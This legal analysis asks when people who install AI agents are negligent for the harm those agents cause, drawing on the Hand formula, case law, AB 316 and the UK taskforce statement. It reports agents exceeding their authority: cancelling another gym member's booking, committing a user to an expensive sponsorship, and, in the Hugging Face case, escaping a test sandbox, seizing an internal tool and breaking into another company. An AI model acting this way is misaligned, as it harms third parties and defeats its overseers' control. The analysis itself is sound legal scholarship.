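Some measures protect third parties as a side effect. A container that hides the operator's files from the agent also hides any clients' letters among them. A firewall keeps the agent away from unlisted websites, and a person who checks outgoing messages can stop harmful ones before they are sent. Backups can restore the operator's own data, including any customer records, but they can't undo changes the agent made on someone else's system.

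In the Melbourne gym case, even a perfect sandbox that let Andrew Bird's agent connect only to the gym would not have stopped it from cancelling another member's place. The agent would still have had Bird's login, and the firewall would have let the request through like any other message to the gym. A broker that let the agent manage only Bird's own bookings would have blocked the request, but Bird would have needed to understand the gym's software well enough to write that rule. An approval step might have worked if it had shown whose place the agent was about to cancel.

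The most reliable fix was on the gym's server, which the operator did not control. After the case, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations that build online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. It advised individuals to review, approve and monitor what their agents do, particularly where the agents may interact with third-party services or other users.

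### The official advice and its cost

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Their examples of excessive permissions are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Organisations should begin with limited access and extend it gradually, test their plans for responding to failures, and keep a way to reverse what an agent has done. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. The Australian Signals Directorate's August advice recommends the same limits on tasks and access for individuals, and tells them to avoid handing over broad decision-making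 authority.

Taken literally, this advice rules out much of what people install agents to do. Almost any inbox contains medical letters, contracts or password-reset links, so an agent that reads email is usually doing sensitive work. The agencies don't seem to expect strict compliance everywhere, since they also explain how to supervise agents that can delete critical records. Their advice is more useful as a default that operators should need a reason to depart from, although its legal weight is a separate matter.

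The benefits of wider access are real but hard to measure. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, but keen users may have adopted it first. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that constant supervision removes an agent's main advantage, and that a programmer can avoid it by letting the agent work freely inside a strong boundary. They don't think this is feasible yet for general-purpose agents. A programmer's agent can work on a copy until someone has checked the result, but an agent that makes bookings and answers email has to act on real bookings and messages.

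The advice about access matters more than the advice about tasks. An operator who looked only at the task would have approved booking a gym class or renumbering pages, because both sound low-risk. In both cases, the harm depended on what else the agent's access allowed it to do.

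## When would granting access count as negligence?

Granting an agent access is negligent if the operator owed the injured person a duty of care and failed to take a precaution that a reasonable person in the operator's position would have taken. Installing an agent isn't careless in itself. A reasonable person would take a precaution if the harm is likely or serious enough to justify the effort and expense.

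Judges developed these rules in cases about haystacks, barges and surgeons, and have hardly applied them to AI agents. The rules are settled, but any account of how a court would apply them to an installed agent is an argument by analogy. Mallesons, an Australian law firm, wrote in *Agentic AI* (early 2026) that it knew of no Australian case about liability for what an AI agent had done. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) describes negligence as the general default in the United States and argues that it can handle such harms with some adjustment.

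### To whom does the operator owe a duty?

In the United States, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm, including damage to tangible property, ordinarily owe a duty of care to anyone they put at risk. English courts apply the duties that earlier cases established, such as a driver's duty to other road users, and extend them cautiously to closely similar situations. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this approach in *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018). Australian courts weigh features of the parties' relationship, including how much control the defendant had over the risk and how well the claimant could have protected themselves.

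If an agent controls a workshop's heating and starts a fire that spreads next door, the operator almost certainly owed the neighbour a duty of care. An accountant whose agent loses a client's records is in a similar position, because accountants already owe clients that duty in the work they take on.

Third parties, such as people in the operator's address book, have a harder case. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses a self-driving car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI. Most third parties are like the patient. They can't protect themselves from an agent they don't know about, which is a reason to recognise a duty of care. But they have often lost only time, data or money, and courts restrict duties to prevent purely financial loss. Mallesons discusses negligence only for agents that can affect the physical world, where the harm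 is damage to property, injury or death.

### Hobbyists, professionals and companies

Courts judge an operator by what a reasonable person would have done, even if the operator sincerely tried to be careful. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English farmer built a haystack that was liable to catch fire. When neighbours repeatedly warned him, he said he would chance it. The stack caught fire and burned down another man's cottages, and the court rejected the farmer's argument that he had used his own best judgement. An operator who sincerely believed that a line in AGENTS.md would control the agent could expect a court to reject the same argument if a reasonable person would have known better.

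The reasonable person needn't be an expert. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a door handle himself, and a visitor fell when it came off in his hand. The Court of Appeal compared the householder with a reasonably competent amateur carpenter doing that kind of job and found him not liable. A hobbyist who installs OpenClaw at home would probably face a similar comparison. A competent amateur reads the installation warnings and doesn't give a new program every household password, but few amateurs could configure a credential broker. Some jobs are too risky for an amateur to attempt, and connecting an agent to other people's medical records may be one of them.

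A professional has to show the skill of the profession. A solicitor who lets an agent into client files may know nothing about prompt injection, but a competent solicitor knows that the files are confidential and would get advice before giving new software access. Companies can be expected to do even more, since they can test an agent before using it on live systems, hire people who understand permissions, and find out what their staff have installed.

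Herbosch argues that the law should hold users more accountable the better able they are to make informed decisions about deploying AI. This is close to existing practice, since American courts take a defendant's above-average knowledge into account. A security engineer who runs an agent at home without a sandbox may therefore be careless even if a neighbour with the same set-up is not.

### Where the carelessness might lie

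A claimant has to identify something the operator should have done differently. The operator makes relevant decisions at five points, and carelessness at any one of them can be enough.

**Choosing the agent.** Models differ greatly in how often they obey planted instructions or break rules, and some test results are public. An operator who picks a small, old model to read strangers' email has taken on a risk that a reasonable person might have avoided. But users can't inspect a model for defects. Herbosch thinks that developers are best placed to find and fix such problems, and that it makes little sense to shift responsibility to users for systems too complex for them to understand.

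The access an operator grants sets the upper limit on the damage an agent can do. The decision to grant it is easy to examine afterwards because the permissions are usually on record. A court would compare what the agent could do with what the task required. This comparison is harder when the operator misunderstood the permission, as PocketOS apparently did with its Railway token. Whether PocketOS was careless towards the rental companies would depend on whether a competent software business would have checked what the token allowed.

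An operator will struggle to justify leaving an obvious rule out of the agent's instructions, because a clear rule takes a minute to write. It can also be careless to give the agent a bad instruction, such as not to stop until the job is done.

Mallesons expects courts to consider which mitigations an organisation had in place and how much human oversight there was. It warns that replacing a person with an agent without appropriate testing and safeguards may sometimes be negligent. A formal approval step may not be much of a defence. If a manager approves nearly every request within seconds, a claimant could argue that no reasonable person would have relied on that step.

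**Reacting to warnings.** Even if a first accident was hard to foresee, a second is much easier to predict. An operator whose agent has already messaged strangers without permission, and who leaves its access unchanged, is in much the same position as the farmer who was warned about his haystack.

Proving negligence can be difficult because the operator holds the logs. In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to understand how an AI system works to assign liability. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. This inference is weaker against the operator of an installed agent. A wiped folder suggests that someone was careless, but it could have been the operator, the model's developer or the company that wrote the agent software.

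### The Hand formula

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) provides the best-known test of whether a precaution was worth taking. A barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had worked on its mooring lines. It struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He wrote that the answer depends on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is careless if

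B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours, and so was partly responsible for its own loss.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it. For these, the useful comparison is between the burden of an extra precaution and the expected loss it prevents:

B < (P before − P after) × L

Suppose a bookkeeper uses an agent to sort her clients' files, and each year there is a 2% chance that it destroys records worth $40,000 to them, for an expected loss of $800 a year. All the figures in this example are invented. She can tell the agent to leave the original files alone, which lowers the chance to 1.5%. She can also run it under a separate account that can't delete the originals, which costs her $250 a year in time and inconvenience.

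| Precautions | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Prevented by the latest step | Cost of that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $800 | – | – |
| Instruction | 1.5% | $600 | $200 | Almost nothing |
| Instruction and separate account | 0.5% | $200 | $400 | $250 |

The instruction was well worth giving, but her clients still face an expected loss of $600 a year. The account would reduce that loss by $400 for $250, so on these figures it is careless to go without it. She can say "I told it not to" in answer to a claim that she gave no instruction, but that doesn't answer a claim that she should also have restricted the agent's access.

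The same reasoning limits what she has to do. If she could lower the chance from 0.5% to 0.1% by paying someone $3,000 a year to check the agent's work every day, she would prevent only $160 of expected loss, so the formula doesn't require her to do it.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the result for the separate account:

| Change to the example | Expected loss the account prevents | Cost | Careless to omit it? |
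|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $250 | Yes |
| The records are worth $20,000 | $200 | $250 | No |
| The records are worth $1 million | $10,000 | $250 | Yes |
| The instruction alone lowers the chance to 0.6% | $40 | $250 | No |
| The account costs $500 a year | $400 | $500 | No |
| The records are online, so the account lowers the chance only to 1.2% | $120 | $250 | No |

With the other figures unchanged, the instruction would have to bring the chance below 1.125%, preventing about 44% of the losses instead of 25%, before she could reasonably skip the account. Experiments with written limits have found larger effects than that in some settings and much smaller ones in others, so neither an operator nor a claimant can assume they know whether an instruction is good enough.

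The burden of a precaution includes lost usefulness as well as money. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, network limits reduced the work that coding agents completed by about a quarter, while limits on file locations did not reduce it. An operator therefore has a better excuse for leaving the network open than for leaving the whole disk open.

The formula's main weakness is that nobody knows P. Nobody can tell from public incidents how often agents cause harm, and a bookkeeper can't measure the risk on her own computer. Hand acknowledged in a later case that the factors seldom allow a real calculation. Herbosch adds that the test is hard to apply to systems as unpredictable and opaque as AI agents. In practice, judges and juries weigh the same factors without figures.

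English and Australian courts also weigh the risk of harm against the burden of preventing it. Victoria's Wrongs Act, for example, lists as factors the probability of harm, its likely seriousness, the burden of precautions and the social utility of the activity. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), an appeal from Australia, the Privy Council in London held that a reasonable person wouldn't ignore even a small risk of serious damage if it was easy to prevent. Many of the protections that agent software includes but leaves off by default are easy ways to prevent such damage.

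### "Everyone runs it this way"

An operator might argue that most people give their agents the same access. Some evidence supports this. Most Claude Code users have loosened its permission checks at some point, and OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default.

Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Hand. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs would have gone into harbour if their crews had heard the radio forecasts, but neither had a working receiver, and few coastal tug companies supplied one. Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must decide what counts as reasonable care.

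The radios were cheap, reliable and already on sale, and a claimant could point out that the same is true of containers and separate user accounts. An operator could reply that some restrictions prevent an agent from doing its job, while radios didn't interfere with a tug's work. The operator could also argue that there is no settled practice yet. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that claimants who must prove an AI company negligent have a harder case than they would under strict liability, especially while norms of reasonable practice are still emerging. The same should apply to operators, most of whom have been using agents for less than a year.

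Custom can also count against an operator. If most accountancy firms start keeping agents out of client folders, a firm that doesn't will have to explain why. For professionals, English courts give accepted practice more weight than Hand did. A doctor who followed a responsible body of medical opinion is usually not negligent, unless that opinion doesn't stand up to logical analysis. Probably no profession has a body of opinion on installed agents yet.

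### Official guidance and warnings

Joint guidance from six cyber agencies advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but it isn't law. In the United States, ignoring such advice isn't negligence in itself, as breaking a safety statute can be. Britain's Highway Code falls between advice and statute because an Act of Parliament lets courts consider a breach of it, but the agencies' guidance has no such backing.

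Published guidance can help a claimant show that people knew about a risk, which makes the harm easier to call foreseeable, and that a practical precaution existed. How much it helps depends on who published it, for whom and when. In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority publicly warned about the security risks of OpenClaw and similar agents. A Dutch company that connected OpenClaw to its customer records in March would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known about those risks. The warning would be much weaker evidence against a hobbyist in Ohio, who had no reason to follow Dutch regulators. Because the authority enforces privacy law, its warning is also better evidence about leaks of personal data than about an agent that deletes files or spends money.

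Specific advice is more useful to a claimant than general caution. If the advice is not to give an agent write access to its logs, an operator either followed it or didn't. Advice to limit agents to non-sensitive tasks, taken literally, would make nearly everyone with an email agent careless, and a court is unlikely to go that far. An operator who read the guidance, departed from it for a reason and added another protection would be in a much better position than one who never read it.

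Warnings from an agent's developers, such as those in OpenClaw's documentation, may matter most because they reach the people who install it. Herbosch argues that negligence law works best against users who are well aware of a system's risks and use it recklessly. A clear warning makes that awareness easier to prove, which shifts some responsibility from the developer to the operator. A warning buried deep in the documentation is less effective.

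### Is it like lending someone a car?

Lawyers compare a new technology to older situations that resemble it. American courts hold people liable for negligent entrustment if they give something dangerous to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. English and Australian courts can reach similar results through ordinary negligence.

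The comparison with lending a car is attractive because it focuses on the decision to grant access. The lender is at fault for handing over the keys, even though someone else drove. An operator who gives a bank login to an agent that has already made unauthorised purchases seems to have done much the same.

However, negligent entrustment assumes that a second person receives the dangerous thing. An agent isn't a person, and it is hard to say whether it corresponds to the driver who borrows a car or to the car itself. A lender is also liable only if they had a reason to distrust the particular borrower, such as the smell of alcohol. An agent may work well for months and then fail in a new way, so the operator may know only that agents in general sometimes go wrong. Finally, the doctrine developed around physical objects and injuries, and it is being applied here to logins. It fits much better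 when a company gives a powerful agent to an untrained employee, because a person then receives the risky tool.

Negligent supervision could also apply. An employer can be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training, supervising or keeping an employee who harms someone, and an operator makes much the same decisions about an agent.

Agents differ from employees in ways that affect a negligence claim. Claimants usually have to show that the employee committed a wrong and that the employer should have known this employee was dangerous. Software can't commit a legal wrong, as Mallesons implies when it describes agents as IT systems and not employees. An employer can learn from an employee's record, but an agent's record may become out of date overnight. Mallesons warns that an agent can suddenly behave differently when someone changes its underlying model or tools. A supervisor can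 usually interrupt a person in time, but an agent can delete thousands of files before anyone reacts, so effective supervision has to be in place before the agent starts.

A court may not need either analogy, because ordinary negligence already covers someone who starts a machine and leaves it unattended. The barge owner in *Carroll Towing* lost on much the same basis.

### Was Andrew Bird careless?

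The cancelled place in the Melbourne gym class is a useful test of the standard of care because the facts are simple. Nobody is known to have sued Bird over it, and negligence law may not compensate the loss of a place on a waitlist. Under Victoria's Wrongs Act, the other gym member would have to show that the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and that a reasonable person in Bird's position would have taken precautions against it.

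The member's best argument is that Bird already knew the agent would go around the gym's rules, because it had told him that it had booked classes, or could book them, several weeks beyond the gym's limit. His next request was about moving up a queue, which could only happen if someone else moved down or dropped out. A reasonable person might have added "but don't change anything yet", or required approval for any action that affected another member. Bird was also head of AI at a technology company, and Anthropic had already published its finding that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking.

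The Hand formula supports the member's case on this point, even though the stakes were low. In Aikido's simulation of the gym's system, the agent cancelled another member's reservation in two of ten conversations. If Bird's risk was similar and a place was worth $20, the expected loss was $4, and typing one more sentence would have cost much less.

Bird has a reasonable defence. Booking a gym class is a low-risk task of the sort that cautious people recommend for agents. He gave the agent only his own login, and anyone would assume that a gym's server stops one member from cancelling another's place. He asked whether moving up was possible but didn't tell the agent to do it. When he learned what had happened, he told it to undo the cancellation and had it draft a report to the software's provider.

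The timing also favors Bird, because a court should judge him by what a reasonable person would have known in April 2026. The six agencies published their guidance in May, the AI companies began to disclose their models' break-ins in July, and Aikido ran its experiment after the case became public. Aikido's two-in-ten figure shows what the risk probably was, but it doesn't show how high Bird should have thought the risk was in April.

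Giving the agent the login was probably not careless. The request about the waitlist is harder to defend, because by then Bird had a warning and could have taken a precaution that required almost no effort. That judgment relies on the ABC's account, since Bird's own post leaves out the request. An operator who did the same today would have a weaker case. Legal experts told Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* that as break-ins by agents become more frequent, it could become easier to argue that they were foreseeable. The same reasoning applies to smaller accidents reported in newspapers around the world.

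### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

The first major court cases about a break-in by an agent concern OpenAI, whose models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI both developed and operated those agents. None of the cases tests whether someone who merely installed an agent was negligent, and the two suits about the attack don't rely on negligence.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants challenge unlawful business practices. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems, or causing others to access them, without permission. It also cites a new California statute that bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The most detailed account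 is Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), from a small outlet that quotes the complaint at length.

The complaint contains several allegations that would matter in a negligence case:

- OpenAI tested the agents without the filters it normally uses to block high-risk hacking.
- The agents reached the internet by 26 May, through a flaw in an internal software tool, and took administrator control of that tool on 26 June.
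- OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later.
- On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part.

The restart on 7 July resembles a failure to react to a warning, and LASST clearly presents it as one. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit claims that OpenAI knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the attack a serious incident but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

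LASST may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue, because the agents didn't attack it. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's might succeed. Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. LASST is seeking payment of its legal fees and a court order that forbids OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation, including through its agents. It isn't asking for damages.

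State officials began investigating in August. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also demanded that it stop the tests until it could run them responsibly. On 24 August, Alabama issued a subpoena for documents to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of running the model "without reasonable controls or oversight". That wording is close to the language of negligence, but the investigation rests on consumer protection law.

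California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. It appears to be the first state to do so, according to BBC reporting cited in *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, broadly an unreasonable interference with the rights of the general public, and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack foreseeable. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, and it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

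OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This argument from custom has the weakness that Hand identified in *The T.J. Hooper*. If all the labs test their agents without adequate containment, they may all be careless. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the company also says it has worked extensively and openly since July to understand and correct the problem. California disputes that OpenAI has been open. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

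| Action | Legal basis | Negligence claim? | What the claimant or state wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama's investigation, August | Consumer protection law | No | Documents and data |
| LASST's suit, September | Unfair Competition Law, based on the computer crime law | No | A court order and legal fees |
| California's suit, November | Public nuisance and Unfair Competition Law | No | A court order, surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation |
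| Florida's suit over ChatGPT, June | Several grounds, including consumer protection law and public nuisance | Yes | Damages, penalties and a court order |

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a negligence claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but it began before the Hugging Face attack and concerns ChatGPT. On 28 September, Florida also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

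Both suits over the attack are at an early stage, and their allegations are unproven. A ruling against OpenAI could establish what a well-resourced company knew and when, which later claimants might use to argue that harm by agents was foreseeable. It wouldn't determine how much care a bookkeeper owes her clients when she connects an agent to their files.

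## Does the agent's autonomy or an attacker's act excuse the operator?

An agent's autonomy doesn't by itself excuse a careless operator, and neither does the crime of someone who tricked the agent. Either can still help the operator's defence, because a claimant must prove that the operator's carelessness caused the harm. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness. Even then, legal causation limits liability for remote consequences. American courts call this limit proximate cause or scope of liability, and English courts usually call it remoteness.

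### Would the harm have happened anyway?

In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a night watchman went to hospital after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty carelessly failed to examine him, and the watchman died. The hospital wasn't liable, because proper treatment would have come too late to save him.

A claimant harmed by an agent must likewise identify the precaution the operator should have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. If an omitted precaution would have lowered the chance of an accident, the share of accidents it would have prevented is

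(P before − P after) / P before

If statistics are the only evidence, the claimant must show that the missing precaution would have prevented more than half of such losses. In the invented example of the bookkeeper whose agent may destroy her clients' records, an instruction lowers the yearly chance of this from 2% to 1.5%, which prevents only a quarter of the losses. Omitting the instruction was careless, but a client would struggle to prove that the omission caused the loss. A separate account for the agent lowers the chance from 1.5% to 0.5%, which prevents two thirds of the remaining losses. A client therefore has a better claim about the agent's access than about the missing instruction. Courts rarely decide causation by arithmetic, and a log of the particular accident may be much better evidence.

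An operator might argue that an approval step would have made no difference, because he would have clicked "yes" without reading the request. This argument is little help in English law, because the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that defendants can't escape liability by showing that they would have been careless at the next step too. The court would ask what a careful operator would have done with the request.

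Sometimes nobody can reconstruct what the agent would have done. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes several ways English courts might deal with this. If the defendant's carelessness caused the gap in the evidence, a court may view the claimant's evidence generously, as the Court of Appeal did in 2010 for a seaman whose employer had never measured the noise on its ships. An operator who should have kept logs but didn't could be treated the same way. Experts can also rerun the agent, much as Aikido did with its imitation gym. A more radical option is to accept proof that the carelessness materially increased the risk. The House of Lords did this in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) for workers exposed to asbestos by several employers, but later courts have mostly confined the exception to similar diseases.

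### How broadly should a court describe the harm?

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. It gives the example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The hunter is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if she drops the gun and breaks her toe, because the risk of a shooting is what made his conduct careless. The rule concerns physical harm, so applying it to lost data or bookings is partly an analogy.

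The result can depend on how a judge describes the risk. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish appeal, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal ruled for the employer because it treated the eruption as a different danger from a splash, though it could have described the injury as a foreseeable burn.

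Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects the same dispute over AI agents, with claimants describing the risk in general terms and defendants pointing to the particular chain of events. Most people would have thought it far-fetched beforehand that an agent would cancel a stranger's booking at the Melbourne gym, but nobody who had read about agents would have been surprised that it exceeded its task.

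*Hughes* supports a description between these two, which specifies the kind of harm and the people at risk but not the mechanism. For the gym, that might be "the agent will interfere with other members' bookings to get its user a place". If a court required operators to foresee the exact chain of events, they would escape liability for nearly every new kind of mistake. Requiring them to foresee only that agents exceed their tasks would make almost any accident count as foreseeable, so foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

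Abungu summarises two writers who also favour fairly general descriptions of what must be foreseeable. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Herbosch asks whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu would relax the foreseeability requirement mainly in personal injury claims against developers, because developers choose to build systems that are hard to understand and predict. That reason doesn't apply to operators, who had no part in designing the model. But operators choose what the agent can access, and they can often foresee what that access would allow.

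### Can users foresee what an agent will do?

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) sets out the case that nobody may be responsible for an agent's crime. He imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme. The agent isn't a legal person, its developer didn't foresee the scheme, and the user neither intended it nor could have predicted the agent's actions. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

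An operator could use this argument in a negligence case, but it would be weaker there. Krook writes about criminal law, where the prosecution often has to prove intent. A negligence claimant doesn't have to prove intent, only that a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of that kind. Krook also considers the gap unjust and proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for users whose agents cause harm through commonly known risks.

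Another version of the argument does apply to negligence. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) draws on research into AI and human cognition to argue that people shouldn't be expected to foresee harmful AI actions, because AI systems often behave in ways that no person would. What people can foresee therefore depends largely on how carefully the system's creators investigate it. This is a fair defence for a hobbyist whose agent fails in a way that no developer has documented, but it helps much less when the agent's documentation warns of the danger. Under the paper's standard, people would still be judged by how responsibly they acted on what they knew of the system's tendencies.

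In *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* (Lior, 2024), the law professor Anat Lior agrees that the opacity of AI systems makes them harder to predict, but argues that existing law is flexible enough to cope. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) credits her with a more specific argument from *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024), that failures to do what people want are foreseeable as a class even if no one can foresee a particular failure. People already reason this way about dogs and toddlers, who are likely to make some mistake even though it is hard to predict which one.

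Yao takes the reply seriously but objects that it doesn't settle how the parties should share the blame. He discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Everyone involved could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, but that doesn't determine how much of the blame belongs to Heyneman for letting it negotiate unsupervised and how much to a developer that let it make expensive commitments without asking.

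Yao would examine the log of what the user asked, what the agent did and whether anyone confirmed the risky step. He compares a user who sets only a goal with a client who hires an independent contractor and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. He would therefore place much of the responsibility on the developer or deployer that gave the agent unlimited powers, though a user who knowingly granted blanket authority might share it. This comparison protects the operator of a program like OpenClaw less than it seems to, because the person who sets the goal often also connects the accounts and chooses the permissions.

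### The "phantom agent"

Operators may also say that the agent made the harmful choice, not them. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without treating the system as a person. Courts cannot observe anyone's intent directly, so they infer it from behaviour, and they also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. American statutes can bind a person to a contract made by software they deployed, even if no human was watching. Gervais and Nay would attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable people or organisations in a similar way.

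Five factors have been proposed for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional: how far the agent went beyond human direction, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and where it was deployed. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as useful for organising a case but not as a recognised legal test.

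The paper gives a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible for what an agent chooses to do. That answer matters less for negligence, which concerns the operator's own carelessness, whether or not the agent meant to do harm. Holding an operator who was not careless responsible for the agent's conduct would be a different form of liability.

### Which defence does California bar?

California Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system autonomously caused the alleged harm. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it covers operators as well as developers.

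The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, according to its bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Its example of a failed attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

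TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence, and the final law protects it expressly. The probable effect on an operator's arguments is as follows:

| Operator's argument | Under section 1714.46 |
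|---|---|
| The agent did it on its own | Barred |
| The harm would have happened even with proper restrictions | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected this kind of harm | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The developer left an essential protection out | Allowed, as evidence of another party's fault |
| A criminal tricked the agent | Allowed, as evidence about causation and another person's fault |

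The barred argument may be hard to distinguish from one about foreseeability. An operator can't argue that the agent chose to do it, but can argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent to choose that, and the evidence for both arguments may be the same. The section also leaves the claimant's burden of proof unchanged and doesn't make the operator liable for every harm the agent causes.

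### What does the UK legal statement say?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, judges and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. It covers unintended harm under the private law of England and Wales. The statement isn't binding, but it could influence judges. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. He served on the expert group that supported the drafting, so his view of the statement's authority isn't independent.

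The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The words "of the kind" suggest that the risk can be described fairly generally. Much would depend on what the AI could do, how much autonomy it had, and how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it. Mandagere explains that the statement compares an autonomous AI with a child. An adult who carelessly leaves a child with something dangerous usually can't blame the child for what happens next, even if the child acted deliberately.

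The taskforce uses "highly likely" when discussing whether an autonomous act breaks the chain of causation, so the phrase does not mean that operators are liable for almost anything an agent does. In a negligence claim, the claimant would still have to prove a duty of care and a breach.

The taskforce is more lenient about misuse by criminals. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who presumably knows that some buyers will stab people but generally isn't liable when one does. A developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of an AI system, unless the system is obviously dangerous or the defendant could and should have prevented the misuse.

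According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce expects careless users to be liable in many circumstances for foreseeable harm, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of it. For most installed agents, this suggests that the operator is more likely to be liable than the model's developer. The makers of the agent software fall somewhere between the two, depending on how specialised their product is.

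### When does a criminal's act break the chain?

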